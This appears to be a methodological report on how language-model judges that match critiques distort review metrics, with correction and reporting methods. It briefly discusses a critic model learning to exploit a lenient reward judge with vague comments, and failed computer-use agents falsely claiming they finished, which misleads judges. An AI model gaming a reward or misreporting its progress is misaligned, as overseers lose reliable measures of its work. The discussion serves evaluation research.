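$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{match}_{ij})=\alpha_i+\lambda_j+\gamma s_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how readily judges in general match pair $i$, and $\lambda_j$ is how lenient judge $j$ is. $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge and the critic belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures the same-family effect. Researchers should estimate $\gamma$ separately for pairs that truly match and pairs that truly differ. If it is positive for true matches, judges miss fewer of their own family's correct critiques, and if it is positive for differing pairs, they more often credit critics from their own family with issues those critics did not raise.

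A model from each family could rewrite the same human critiques to isolate the effect of wording, and people could check that the meaning had not changed. The same method would work for references. Isolating the effect of splitting would require every judge to work from every splitter's output.

The test would have to be much larger than most existing validation sets. Detecting a 3-point advantage would take about 440 labelled true matches per critic, given two critics and two judges that disagree on 10% of true matches. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect. Kim and colleagues' labelled set contains 70 true matches in total.

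## How does lenient matching change reported oversight metrics?

Self-preference would favor some critics over others. A judge that accepts too many matches from every critic also distorts results, because small error rates on single pairs can produce large errors in recall or overlap. The size of these errors depends mainly on how rare true matches are and how many critiques each reviewer writes.

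### The apparent match rate

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of true matches, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge reports a match for a share $Se$ of the true matches and a share $1-Sp$ of the other pairs, so the match rate it reports is

$$p=Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

With the sensitivity of .871 and specificity of .968 that Kim and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, a judge reports a match rate of 3.2% when no pairs match, 7.4% when 5% match and 45.2% when half of them do. The two kinds of error cancel out when

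$$\pi=\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)}$$

which is about 20% for this judge. Below that prevalence it overstates the match rate, and above it the judge understates it. Pairs of critiques from two AI models happen to lie almost exactly at this point, which is why correcting for the judge's errors barely changes their match rate (20.7% before and 20.9% after). Pairs from two human reviewers lie far below it.

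### Many comments, many chances

Recall is more exposed to false matches than the match rate is, because one false match is usually enough to turn a missed issue into a found one. If a critic writes $n$ comments and none of them raises the issue, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-Sp^{\,n}$$

Now suppose the critic truly finds a share $R$ of the issues, each with one comment. Its reported recall is then

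$$R'=R\left[1-(1-Se)Sp^{\,n-1}\right]+(1-R)\left(1-Sp^{\,n}\right)$$

The first term covers the issues the critic found, and the second covers the issues it missed. The table applies both formulas to a critic that truly finds 25% of the issues, again using a sensitivity of .871 and a specificity of .968.

| Comments per review | Chance that a missed issue counts as found | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|
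| 5 | 15% | 33% |
| 11 | 30% | 45% |
| 36 | 69% | 76% |

The judge is right about more than 95% of the pairs in every row. The last two rows use the median review lengths that Fichtl and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, which are 11 points for human reviews and 36 for GPT-5 reviews. These counts include praise as well as criticism, so probably fewer of the points could match a weakness.

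These figures are close to a worst case because they assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. False matches probably cluster. The judge may wrongly match a vague reference such as "the evaluation is weak" to several comments, but that reference can count as found only once. If all the false matches involved the same tenth of the references, at most a tenth could wrongly count as found, however many comments the critic wrote. Specificity may also be higher on ordinary pairs than on Kim and colleagues' labelled set, which contained an unusually large share of near misses.

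Published results confirm that the worst case is too pessimistic. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the human reviewers' weaknesses at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*, both below the 69% that the formula gives for a review with no true matches. Fichtl and colleagues also report that GPT-5 covered 46% of the essential human concerns but only 12% of the minor ones. Even if every match with a minor concern were false, the false-match rate would be only about 0.4% per pair, assuming 36 independent chances to match each concern. The rate for essential concerns could be higher, since they are probably broader and so easier to match by mistake.

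### Longer reviews

Longer reviews can have higher recall because they contain more true findings, because the judge makes more false matches, or both. Kim and colleagues raised a GPT-5.4 reviewer's limit from 5 critiques to 15 in a benchmark built from their data. The reviewer's output rose from 3.6 critiques per paper to 7.4, and its recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. If the judge falsely matched 3.2% of pairs, independently of one another, false matches from the additional critiques alone would have raised recall to about 35%, accounting for roughly half of the increase.

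The true contribution of false matches is probably smaller. OpenAIReview, a reviewing platform that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 18.6 critiques per paper and had a recall of 41.0%. Kim and colleagues' own reviewer had a recall of 39.0% with the same model and only 4.7 critiques per paper. At a false-match rate of 3.2%, 18.6 irrelevant critiques would have produced a recall of 45%, so the judge must have made fewer independent false matches than that. GPT-5.4's additional critiques also don't look like padding, since the share that a model judge rated as correct, significant and well supported stayed at about 95%.

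Fichtl and colleagues handle length by asking what recall a long review would have if it were as short as a human one. For each paper, they calculate the average number of weaknesses that one human reviewer raises, $K$. They then take every possible set of $K$ weaknesses from the AI review and average the coverage over these sets. If $m$ of the review's $N$ critiques match a reference, that reference receives a credit of

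$$1-\binom{N-m}{K}\bigg/\binom{N}{K}$$

With 36 critiques cut to 11, a reference gets 31% credit if one critique matches it and 52% if two do. Before this adjustment, GPT-5 covered about twice as many of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised as another human reviewer did (52% against 27% at ICLR, and 33% against 14% at *Nature Communications*). After it, GPT-5 was roughly level with the human reviewers.

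The adjustment gives long and short reviews the same number of chances for a false match, but it doesn't remove the false matches. It may also be unfair to the AI reviewer, because a reviewer limited to 11 points would presumably choose the most important ones, while points are kept at random under the adjustment. Raw coverage is more relevant to an author who will read the whole review, and adjusted coverage is more relevant to an editor who wants to know whose individual points are more useful.

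Adding comments should never lower recall if the matching rule stays the same. Kumar and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 29.3% alone, but that recall fell to between 19.5% and 22.6% when they pooled its findings with those of a second model. The pooled list contains everything Haiku found, so the two analyses can't have used the same scoring. The lower figures are therefore poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that combining models does not help.

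### Same target or same criticism

Researchers can also deliberately choose a more lenient matching rule. Kim and colleagues report the share of one human reviewer's critiques that other reviewers match under two rules. The strict rule requires the same target and the same criticism, while the lenient rule requires only the same target.

| Compared with one human reviewer | Same criticism | Same target |
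|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 25.8% | 43.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 27.1% | 64.2% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 46.3% | 83.0% |

One AI reviewer covers almost exactly as much as another human reviewer under the strict rule, but 20 points more under the lenient rule. The AI reviewers look at the same parts of a paper as the human reviewer but often object to something else about them. If three AI reviewers replaced a human reviewer, an author would lose more than half of the specific criticisms, although someone who read only the right-hand column might conclude that the author would keep most of what the human says.

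The human reviews contained 8.8 critiques on average and the AI reviews 4.2, so the human reviews had more chances of a false match. The number of critiques per review therefore does not explain this AI advantage.

The table also shows that a judge can be equally lenient with both reviewers and still favour one of them. Suppose a judge meant to use the strict rule accepts a fifth of the pairs that share only a target. Reported coverage would rise to 29.4% for the human reviewer and 34.5% for the AI reviewer, and the gap between them would grow from about 1 point to 5. The AI reviewer gains more because it has more near misses, which are pairs with the same target but different criticisms. These make up 8.4% of pairs from two human reviewers, 14.8% of human-AI pairs, and 20.2% of pairs from two AI models.

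### Strict prompts, lenient prompts and half credit

*CR-Bench-v2* tested whether a researcher can adjust the judge's leniency through the prompt, using three versions. The main one, called "balanced", counts a comment as a hit if it "identifies or relates to the same issue" as the known bug. The strict prompt requires the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw. The lenient prompt instructs the judge to be generous and credit comments that are "meaningfully related or clearly useful".

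Three judges used these prompts to score two sets of comments by GPT-5.2 on the same 174 bugs. The first set came from a single pass over the code, and the second from Reflexion, in which the model rereads its own review and looks for bugs it missed. Each cell shows the share of bugs counted as found, first for the single pass and then for Reflexion.

| Judge | Balanced prompt | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
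|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4%, 32.2% | 25.9%, 32.8% | 27.0%, 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0%, 34.5% | 24.7%, 32.2% | 23.6%, 31.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.3%, 32.2% | 21.8%, 30.5% | 26.4%, 29.3% |

The strict prompt lowered most of the rates, but the lenient prompt did not reliably raise them. GPT-5.4 found the fewest matches when the prompt told it to be generous, probably because the lenient prompt also has the judge identify the issue the comment describes before deciding whether it is the known bug. That step may have made the judge more careful, much as step-by-step questions helped Claude Opus 4.6 notice changed mechanisms in the study by Byun and colleagues. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict how lenient a judge will be from the prompt's wording, and have to measure the judge's error rates.

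Kumar and colleagues instead count a partial match as half a true positive. When a judge confuses a full match with a partial one, the mistake then changes the score by half a point instead of a whole one. But the judge now has to distinguish partial matches from both full matches and non-matches, and the choice of one half is arbitrary.

The credit given to partial matches can change which critic ranks first. Suppose critic A fully identifies 20 of 100 bugs, while critic B fully identifies 10 and partially identifies another 30. A scores 20% however partial matches are counted. B scores 10% if they earn no credit, 25% if they earn half credit, and 40% if they earn full credit. The two critics tie when a partial match earns a third of full credit. Reporting full and partial matches separately would let readers choose their own weight.

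### Precision, overlap and distinct issues

False matches raise recall, precision and overlap and lower the number of distinct issues. The size of each error depends on a different count.

| Metric | The error grows with |
|---|---|
| Recall | The number of comments the critic writes |
| Precision against a reference list | The number of references |
| Share of AI critiques that no human raised | The number of human critiques |
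| Overlap, as a share of the smaller set | The size of the larger set |
| Distinct issues | The number of pairs from different reviews |

Precision counts a comment as correct if it matches any reference, so a longer reference list gives a wrong comment more chances to be matched by mistake. Missed matches and incomplete lists lower measured precision, so a published figure can be too high or too low.

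A lenient judge would make AI reviewers look less original than they are, even though it would also overstate their recall. Kim and colleagues report that 26.0% of AI critiques have no counterpart in any human review. They compared each AI critique with about 25 human ones on average. If the judge's errors were independent and its specificity were .968, a critique that no human raised would have a 56% chance of at least one false match. Kim and colleagues say they corrected the 26.0% for the judge's errors, but their formula is for the share of matching pairs and doesn't account for the number of comparisons per critique. The true share of new critiques could therefore be well above 26%.

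For overlap, the effect of length follows from a short calculation. If reviews A and B contain $n_A$ and $n_B$ critiques, there are $n_A n_B$ pairs. With a small false-match rate $f=1-Sp$, the judge adds about $f n_A n_B$ false matches. In Gusev's formula, the false part of the overlap is therefore about

$$\frac{f\,n_A n_B}{\min(n_A,n_B)}=f\max(n_A,n_B)$$

A false-match rate of 0.5% would add 3.5 percentage points to the overlap between two reviews with 7 critiques each, and 7 points if each review had 14, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases.

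Gusev found that the average number of problems shared by two ICLR reviews rose from 0.61 in 2026 to 1.10 in 2027. A slightly more lenient judge could explain this rise, but review length can't, because it hardly changed. Two reviews with about 7.3 critiques each form about 53 pairs of critiques, so an increase of 0.9 percentage points in the false-match rate would produce the whole rise. It would also lower the number of new problems that a third review seems to add, which fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Tracking the diversity of reviews with these figures requires a judge whose specificity varies by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point.

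### Do judges lean lenient?

The clearest evidence of a general lenient bias comes from a different task, judging computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate websites and applications. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges. Each judge read a record of what an agent did and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people had independently labelled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements.

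Overall, the judges wrongly accepted three failed runs for every successful run they wrongly rejected. Failures made up 57% of the runs, so equal error rates on failures and successes would have given a ratio of only about 1.3. The ratio was still around two for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task as finished. A few judges were stricter, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which recognised 87.2% of the failures but only 80.9% of the successes.

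Models that judge whether critiques match show no such consistent pattern. GPT-4 reported too many matches in the study by Liang and colleagues, and Jin's system often recorded a full match where only a partial one existed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stricter than the human majority in *CR-Bench-v2*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's only errors in Pradhan and Goley's test were missed matches. GPT-5.4 also wrongly rejected a larger share of matching pairs than it wrongly accepted of non-matching pairs, although it still inflates the match rate when true matches are rare.

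This may be because the agents in the study by Sun and colleagues described their own progress, and the judges' verdicts depended heavily on these descriptions. Removing the agents' written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A failed agent's false claim that it has finished can mislead such a judge. A critique usually contains no claim that it matches the reference, so a matching judge is less likely to be misled into accepting a false match in this way.

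### Match verdicts as training rewards

A developer could also use the judge to train a critic, rewarding the critic for every reference that one of its comments matches. Errors that are tolerable in an average may then cause more trouble, because each verdict is a separate signal about what the critic should do. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge again with random sampling, accuracy stayed about the same but 6% to 9% of the individual verdicts changed. Such changes mostly cancel out in an evaluation.

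Random errors would mainly slow learning. Systematic leniency is worse because the critic can learn to exploit it. Suppose ten known issues remain unfound, and the critic can add either an accurate comment about one of them or a vague one about the work's general quality. With a sensitivity of .871, the expected reward for the accurate comment is about 0.87. If the judge falsely matches the vague comment with 10% of the issues, its expected reward is 1.0, so training would favour it.

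A judge could have a specificity of 97% on ordinary comments and still wrongly accept vague ones as matches, because vague comments may be rare before training. Training the critic would then make them more common. The judge's average specificity would fall as the critic's score improved, so error rates measured before training would no longer apply.

Penalizing the critic for each comment would discourage padding, but not if a vague comment scores higher than an accurate one. In that case, the judge has to get better at rejecting vague comments. Using several judges might not help much. In Sun and colleagues' test, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same runs.

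### When comparisons survive

Researchers often reply that the exact level of a metric matters less than comparisons between critics, and that a judge's errors affect all critics alike. For match rates, this follows from the first formula. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups of pairs, then

$$p_1-p_2=(Se+Sp-1)(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

The group with more true matches also has the higher reported rate, as long as the judge does better than guessing. With GPT-5.4's error rates, the reported difference between the groups is about 16% smaller than the true difference.

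For recall, the two critics must also write the same number of comments. Their reported difference is then

$$R'_1-R'_2=Sp^{\,n-1}(Se+Sp-1)(R_1-R_2)$$

In this worst-case model, a true lead of 10 points would appear as 6 points if both critics write 11 comments, and as less than 3 points if both write 36. The better critic still scores higher, but the study needs many more references to detect its lead. If the critics write different numbers of comments, the ranking can reverse. A critic that truly finds 40% of the issues with 11 comments would have a reported recall of 54%, while one that truly finds 20% with 36 comments would have a reported recall of 74%.

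*CR-Bench-v2* provides some of the best evidence that comparisons between methods can hold up under lenient matching. Reflexion had a higher detection rate than a single pass for all four models tested, with each of the three judges. For GPT-5.2, this was also true under all three judge prompts, with gains of about 3 to 9 points. All three judges could still show a false gain, because the Reflexion prompt encourages the model to add issues and keep doubtful ones, and more comments would raise the chance of a false match with any judge. If loose matches caused the gain, the strict prompt should have reduced it, but with all three judges the gain was larger under the strict prompt than under the balanced one. This suggests that Reflexion does find more bugs.

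Other comparisons in the same benchmark depend on the judge. With Reflexion, GPT-5.2 beats the smaller GPT-5-mini by 32.2% to 28.2% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge. GPT-5-mini wins by 37.4% to 34.5% when GPT-5.4 is the judge, and by 35.6% to 32.2% when DeepSeek V4 Flash is. These differences are small enough that a careful reader would not trust the ranking from any single judge.

The same model can also lead on two benchmarks by very different margins. Kumar and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their own benchmark and on Martian's, which uses different code, references and judge. Haiku's lead in F1 was 6% on their benchmark and 34% on Martian's. On Martian's benchmark, Haiku wrote twice as many comments as Sonnet, and its recall was 41.2% compared with 22.1%. At a false-match rate of 3.2% per pair, the additional comments would account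 for only about 4 of the 19 percentage points between them, because both models wrote few comments per pull request. Length matters much less here than in a comparison between reviews with 11 and 36 points.

When each of Gusev's four models did its own splitting and grouping, measured overlap at ICLR rose by 7.0 to 9.6 points between 2026 and 2027. Overlap between reviews of different papers was only 0.4% to 1.0%, so none of the models often merged unrelated critiques. The rise is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, although all four could have matched critiques more leniently in the newer reviews for the same reason.

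Comparisons between different papers were less reliable in Gusev's data because the main model missed more links on papers that had no reviews flagged as AI-written. In general, a comparison is reliable only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both sides, and a single accuracy figure cannot show whether it does.

Lenient matching may even be why a ranking is stable. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that removes or narrows unsupported critiques before it looks for new ones. Under the paper's strict rule, two critiques match only if they allege the same failure and the same thing would resolve both. A missing proof and a missing convergence analysis are therefore different issues, even if both concern the same theorem. Zhang and colleagues report that giving partial credit to overlapping critiques did not change how the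 systems ranked by coverage.

| System | Critiques per paper | Strict coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with extra computation | 21.9 | 96.1% |
| Earlier system | 17.6 | 95.4% |
| New system | 12.9 | 95.1% |

The systems rank in the same order as they do by review length, which is what false matches would produce if the systems were equally good. They differ by only one point, and coverage is so high that a looser rule could hardly raise it. All the judges were versions of GPT-5.6, so they could share a bias. Zhang and colleagues also tested the systems on papers with and without planted flaws. The system with the longest reviews found slightly more of the flaws than the new system did (96.7% against 95.8%), but it also raised false concerns about more of the papers without flaws (10.8% against 3.3%).

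## How should a match rate be checked, corrected and reported?

A language model judge may compare tens of thousands of pairs of critiques, while people can usually label only a few hundred. Researchers can still use those labels to correct the reported match rate and estimate its uncertainty, but how well this works depends on which pairs they choose and who labels them.

### Choosing the pairs

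Researchers should finish the codebook and the judge's prompt before they draw the sample, and do any tuning on separate pairs. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even adjusting the prompt by eye after reading a few disagreements makes the judge look more accurate on those items than it is on others.

The sample should come from the pairs that the judge compares in the study. A simple random sample would be mostly obvious non-matches, so it makes sense to oversample near misses and pairs that the judge called matches. The table shows how this could work for pairs of critiques from two human reviewers. The shares come from the judge's results in the study by Kim and colleagues, but the human labels are invented.

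| The judge's verdict | Share of all pairs | Pairs labelled | People say "match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 6.0% | 200 | 110 |
| Same target, different criticism | 8.1% | 200 | 8 |
| Different target | 85.9% | 400 | 2 |

People found matches in 120 of the 800 labelled pairs, or 15%, but this figure is far too high because the sample contains so many likely matches. To correct for that, researchers weight each group by its share of all pairs:

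$$0.060\times\frac{110}{200}+0.081\times\frac{8}{200}+0.859\times\frac{2}{400}=4.1\%$$

The 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of 800 pairs. With the same weights, the judge's sensitivity is 81% and its specificity is 97%.

The last group needs many labels even though it contains almost no matches. Each of its labelled pairs represents about 43 others, so one more match among them would raise the estimate by 0.2 points.

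The sampling unit also has to suit the metric. The calculation above corrects the share of pairs that match, but critique recall is the share of references that at least one of the critic's comments matches. Researchers who report recall should therefore sample references and have people compare each one with all of the critic's comments.

### Labelling them

At least two people who know the field should label every sampled pair independently, without knowing who wrote the critiques or what the judge decided. Researchers should shuffle the three groups together, because labelers who know a batch contains only reported matches also know what the judge decided. Hiding who wrote a critique is harder if the AI reviewers all use the same format, as they did in the study by Kim and colleagues. Removing headings and other formatting helps, but having a model rewrite the critiques could change their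 meaning.

Researchers should report how well the human labelers agreed with each other separately from how well the judge agreed with their final labels. They should weight both agreement coefficients the same way as the match rate, since oversampling matches tends to raise alpha. They should also report confidence intervals for both, computed by repeatedly resampling whole papers. Resampling single pairs would make the intervals too narrow, because many pairs from one paper share a critique.

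Disagreement between people also makes the corrected rate less certain. Suppose one person in the example confirmed 120 of the judge's 200 reported matches and the other confirmed 90, while they agreed on everything else. The corrected rate would be 4.4% with the first person's labels and 3.5% with the second's. That gap is larger than the margin of error, so a study should give both figures.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

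Sometimes the labelled pairs come from a different set than the pairs in the study. Kim and colleagues, for example, had no labels for pairs of human critiques. They used the Rogan–Gladen correction, a method published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction takes the earlier formula for the apparent match rate, $p=Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$, and solves it for the true match rate $\pi$:

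$$\pi=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

The numerator removes the false matches that the judge would report if nothing matched. The denominator allows for true matches that the judge misses.

With the judge's sensitivity of .871 and specificity of .968, the 6.0% reported for pairs from two human reviewers becomes

$$\pi=\frac{0.060-0.032}{0.840}\approx3.3\%$$

The published figure is 3.4%, and the small difference is presumably due to rounding. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.7%, so the true overlap between human reviewers could be almost zero or higher than the judge's figure.

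Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, which rests on only 94 non-matching pairs and so has a 95% interval of about .91 to .99. At .99, the corrected match rate would be 5.8%. At .94 or below, false matches alone would account for the whole observed 6.0%, and the corrected rate would be zero. Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from .77 to .93, the two ends of its interval, lowers the corrected rate only from 3.8% to 3.1%.

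Kim and colleagues calculated their interval by repeatedly resampling the papers and redrawing the judge's error rates. The interval reaches zero because in about 8% of these redraws, the judge makes six or more false matches on the 94 pairs, which is enough to bring the corrected rate to zero.

### How many non-matching pairs?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. If the judge compares $n$ pairs in the study, and the labelled set contains $m_0$ non-matching and $m_1$ matching pairs, it is

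$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\pi^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

For the human pairs in Kim and colleagues' data, the middle term makes up 98% of the total. The formula gives a margin of error of 4.1 points, close to the published interval. Having the judge compare more pairs would barely reduce that margin, because the first term is already tiny.

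Keeping only the middle term shows how many non-matching pairs a margin of error $h$ requires:

$$m_0\approx\left(\frac{1.96}{h\,(Se+Sp-1)}\right)^2(1-\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)$$

The table applies this to a true match rate of 3.4%.

| Margin of error | Non-matching pairs if specificity is .968 | If specificity is .99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 390 | 120 |
| 1 point | 1,570 | 480 |
| 0.5 points | 6,290 | 1,910 |

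These numbers are minimums, because the formula treats every pair as independent. The figure of 120 is also unreliable, because a judge with a specificity of .99 would make only about one error on 120 pairs.

When matches are rare, most of the labels should go to non-matching pairs. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the best split, which here suggests about eight non-matching pairs for every matching one. Kim and colleagues had 94 non-matching pairs and 70 matching ones. That split was reasonable for choosing a judge, but its share of non-matching pairs is too small for correcting a low match rate.

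### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid if matches are more common in the labelled set than in the study, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. These rates may differ if the labelled set contains more near misses, longer critiques or a different subject. Kim and colleagues' set has an unusually large share of near misses, so the correction may have removed too many matches.

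Correcting two critics' match rates with the same average error rate can distort the comparison between them, even if that average is right. Suppose 5% of each critic's pairs truly match, and the judge's sensitivity is .87 for both. Its specificity is .99 for critic A, who writes precisely, and .97 for critic B, who writes vaguely. The judge reports match rates of 5.3% for A and 7.2% for B. If the researchers correct both with the average specificity of .98, they get 3.9% and 6.1%. The correction widens the gap from 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points, although the true rates are equal.

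*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which correcting a weak judge's verdicts made the error larger. The test compared two models' accuracy on biology questions with known answers. The first model was truly 4.8 points better, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

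The judge in that test could barely tell the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. For that model, $Se+Sp-1$ was only 0.09, compared with 0.84 for the matching judge in Kim and colleagues' test. Because the correction divides by this quantity, the same mismatch in error rates would bias a corrected match rate much less. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each system and reporting how much they differ between systems. A difference close to zero is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

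### Prediction-powered inference

If people have labelled a random sample of the pairs in the study, researchers can use those labels more directly. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's match rate on all pairs and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

$$\hat\pi=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

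where $\hat p$ is the judge's match rate on the unlabelled pairs, $m$ is the number of labelled pairs, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are 1 if the judge and the people, respectively, call pair $j$ a match. Suppose people find 34 matches in 1,000 random pairs and the judge reports 61. The judge's rate is 2.7 points too high on this sample, so a rate of 6.0% on the other pairs becomes 3.3%.

A refined version, PPI++, relies on the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

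$$\hat\pi_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{lab}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the match rate according to people, and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's match rate on the same labelled pairs. If the judge's match rate is higher in the rest of the study than in the sample, the sample probably contained unusually few matches, so the formula adjusts the human rate upwards. With $\lambda=0$ the estimate is just $\bar Y$, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the same as the first formula. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.46$ in this example.

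The next table compares the methods on 1,000 random pairs from two human reviewers, using the published variance formulas and the error rates that Kim and colleagues measured.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.9 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. When matches are rare, the judge's false matches add almost as much noise as its verdicts remove. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges with their version of the Rogan–Gladen correction on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat using human labels alone.

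The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. On Kim and colleagues' labelled set, $\rho^2$ is 0.72, but with the same error rates it would be only 0.41 for pairs from two human reviewers. At 0.41, 1,000 labels combined with the judge's verdicts estimate the match rate about as precisely as 1,600 labels alone.

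Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study. That is too few for matching, since 30 random pairs of critiques from two human reviewers would contain about one match.

The choice between the methods depends mainly on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on pairs from the study, while Rogan–Gladen can use older labels if the judge's error rates carry over. The formulas above assume a simple random sample, so researchers who oversample some groups have to weight the labels, as in the first example. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a fixed sampling scheme, but newer ones let researchers choose what to label next based on earlier results.

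### Checks that need few or no human labels

**Pairs from different papers.** Critiques of unrelated papers should almost never match, so researchers can test for false matches by comparing them, without labelling any pairs. In the test by Gusev described earlier, overlap between reviews of different papers was 0.4% to 1.0%. For reviews with about seven critiques each, that is a false match in roughly 0.06% to 0.14% of critique pairs.

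Those rates are far below the 3.2% that Kim and colleagues measured on their labelled set, where many of the non-matching pairs shared a target. The control therefore gives roughly the minimum false-match rate. A harder version would use papers on the same narrow topic, or different code changes to the same program. Some matches across papers may not be errors, since a complaint such as "the code is not available" can apply to many papers.

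Pairing critiques with edited copies, some reworded and others with the defect changed, gives pairs with known answers, as described earlier. Testing the judge on a few dozen of these pairs can show whether a new model version or prompt has made it more lenient.

Researchers can recalculate recall using one-to-one assignment, which allows each comment to match only one reference. A vague comment that matches four references then counts once instead of four times. A large drop in recall suggests that the critic relies on comments that are vague or combine several points. A long review can still gain from false matches, because it has many spare comments. The rule is also unfair to a critic that combines several specific points in one comment, unless the researchers split such comments first.

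Reporting the match rate under both a strict and a lenient rule shows how much the result depends on the definition of an issue. For the human pairs above, the judge's match rate is 6.0% if both critiques must make the same criticism and 14.1% if they only need to share a target.

**Other prompts and judges.** *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that standard confidence intervals ignore the variation that comes from rewording the prompt or switching the judge. More data narrows the interval without reducing this variation, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true value. Running a few reasonable prompts and a second model on part of the data would at least show how large the variation is.

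### Replacing the judge with tests

When critiques are about code, researchers can sometimes avoid matching them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents c-CRAB, which checks whether acting on a critic's comments fixes the problem that a human reviewer raised.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues started with 1,313 human comments on 671 pull requests. A model removed questions, praise and other comments that no test could check, which left 595. For each of these, a model tried to write a test that failed on the original code and passed on the later, corrected version. This worked for 481 comments. A coding agent then received each comment and tried to fix the code without seeing the test. The researchers kept the 234 comments for which the agent succeeded.

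One evaluation of AI reviewers gave each reviewer's comments to the same coding agent, which revised the code, and then ran the tests. The revised code passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, depending on which of the four reviewers had commented, and 41.5% of the tests were passed with comments from at least one reviewer.

A test can be stricter than a judge. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field changed to a type without a length limit, because users might run out of space. Claude Code also pointed out that the 200-character limit could be too short, but suggested raising or documenting it. A model judge marked the two comments as raising the same concern, but the test failed because it checked for the new field type in the code.

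Zhang, Ruan and colleagues see this as an advantage of tests, because the suggested fix also matters. But a developer who read Claude Code's comment would have learned about the problem. If the aim is to measure whether a critic found the issue, the judge's verdict seems right and the test too narrow.

This problem could affect much of the benchmark, because 82% of its tests inspect the text or structure of the code without running it. On the 42 tests that do run the code, three of the four reviewers had the same pass rate, 38.1%. On the tests that don't, the same three reviewers' pass rates ranged from 16.1% to 30.7%. The differences between them therefore come entirely from tests that are more likely to depend on a particular fix. Two of the researchers checked whether 50 tests captured the human reviewer's concern, and agreed 84% of the time. Some disagreements concerned tests that covered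 only part of a comment or were too closely tied to one implementation.

A passed test does not prove that the critic found the issue either, since the coding agent may fix it while working on something else. Running the agent with no review, or with a review of different code, would show how often that happens.

Tests also cover only some critiques. Fewer than a fifth of the original comments were selected, and the rest may differ from them. A test cannot determine whether a design is confusing or a research paper overstates its findings. These tests also cannot show whether a critic's additional comments are correct. Two people who checked 92 comments by the four reviewers found 84% of them useful, although many would have received no credit on the benchmark.

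### What to report

Official guidance on model-graded evaluations is recent and still general. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (early 2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias and document every change to the procedure. It does not specify how many human labels they need or how to correct the scores.

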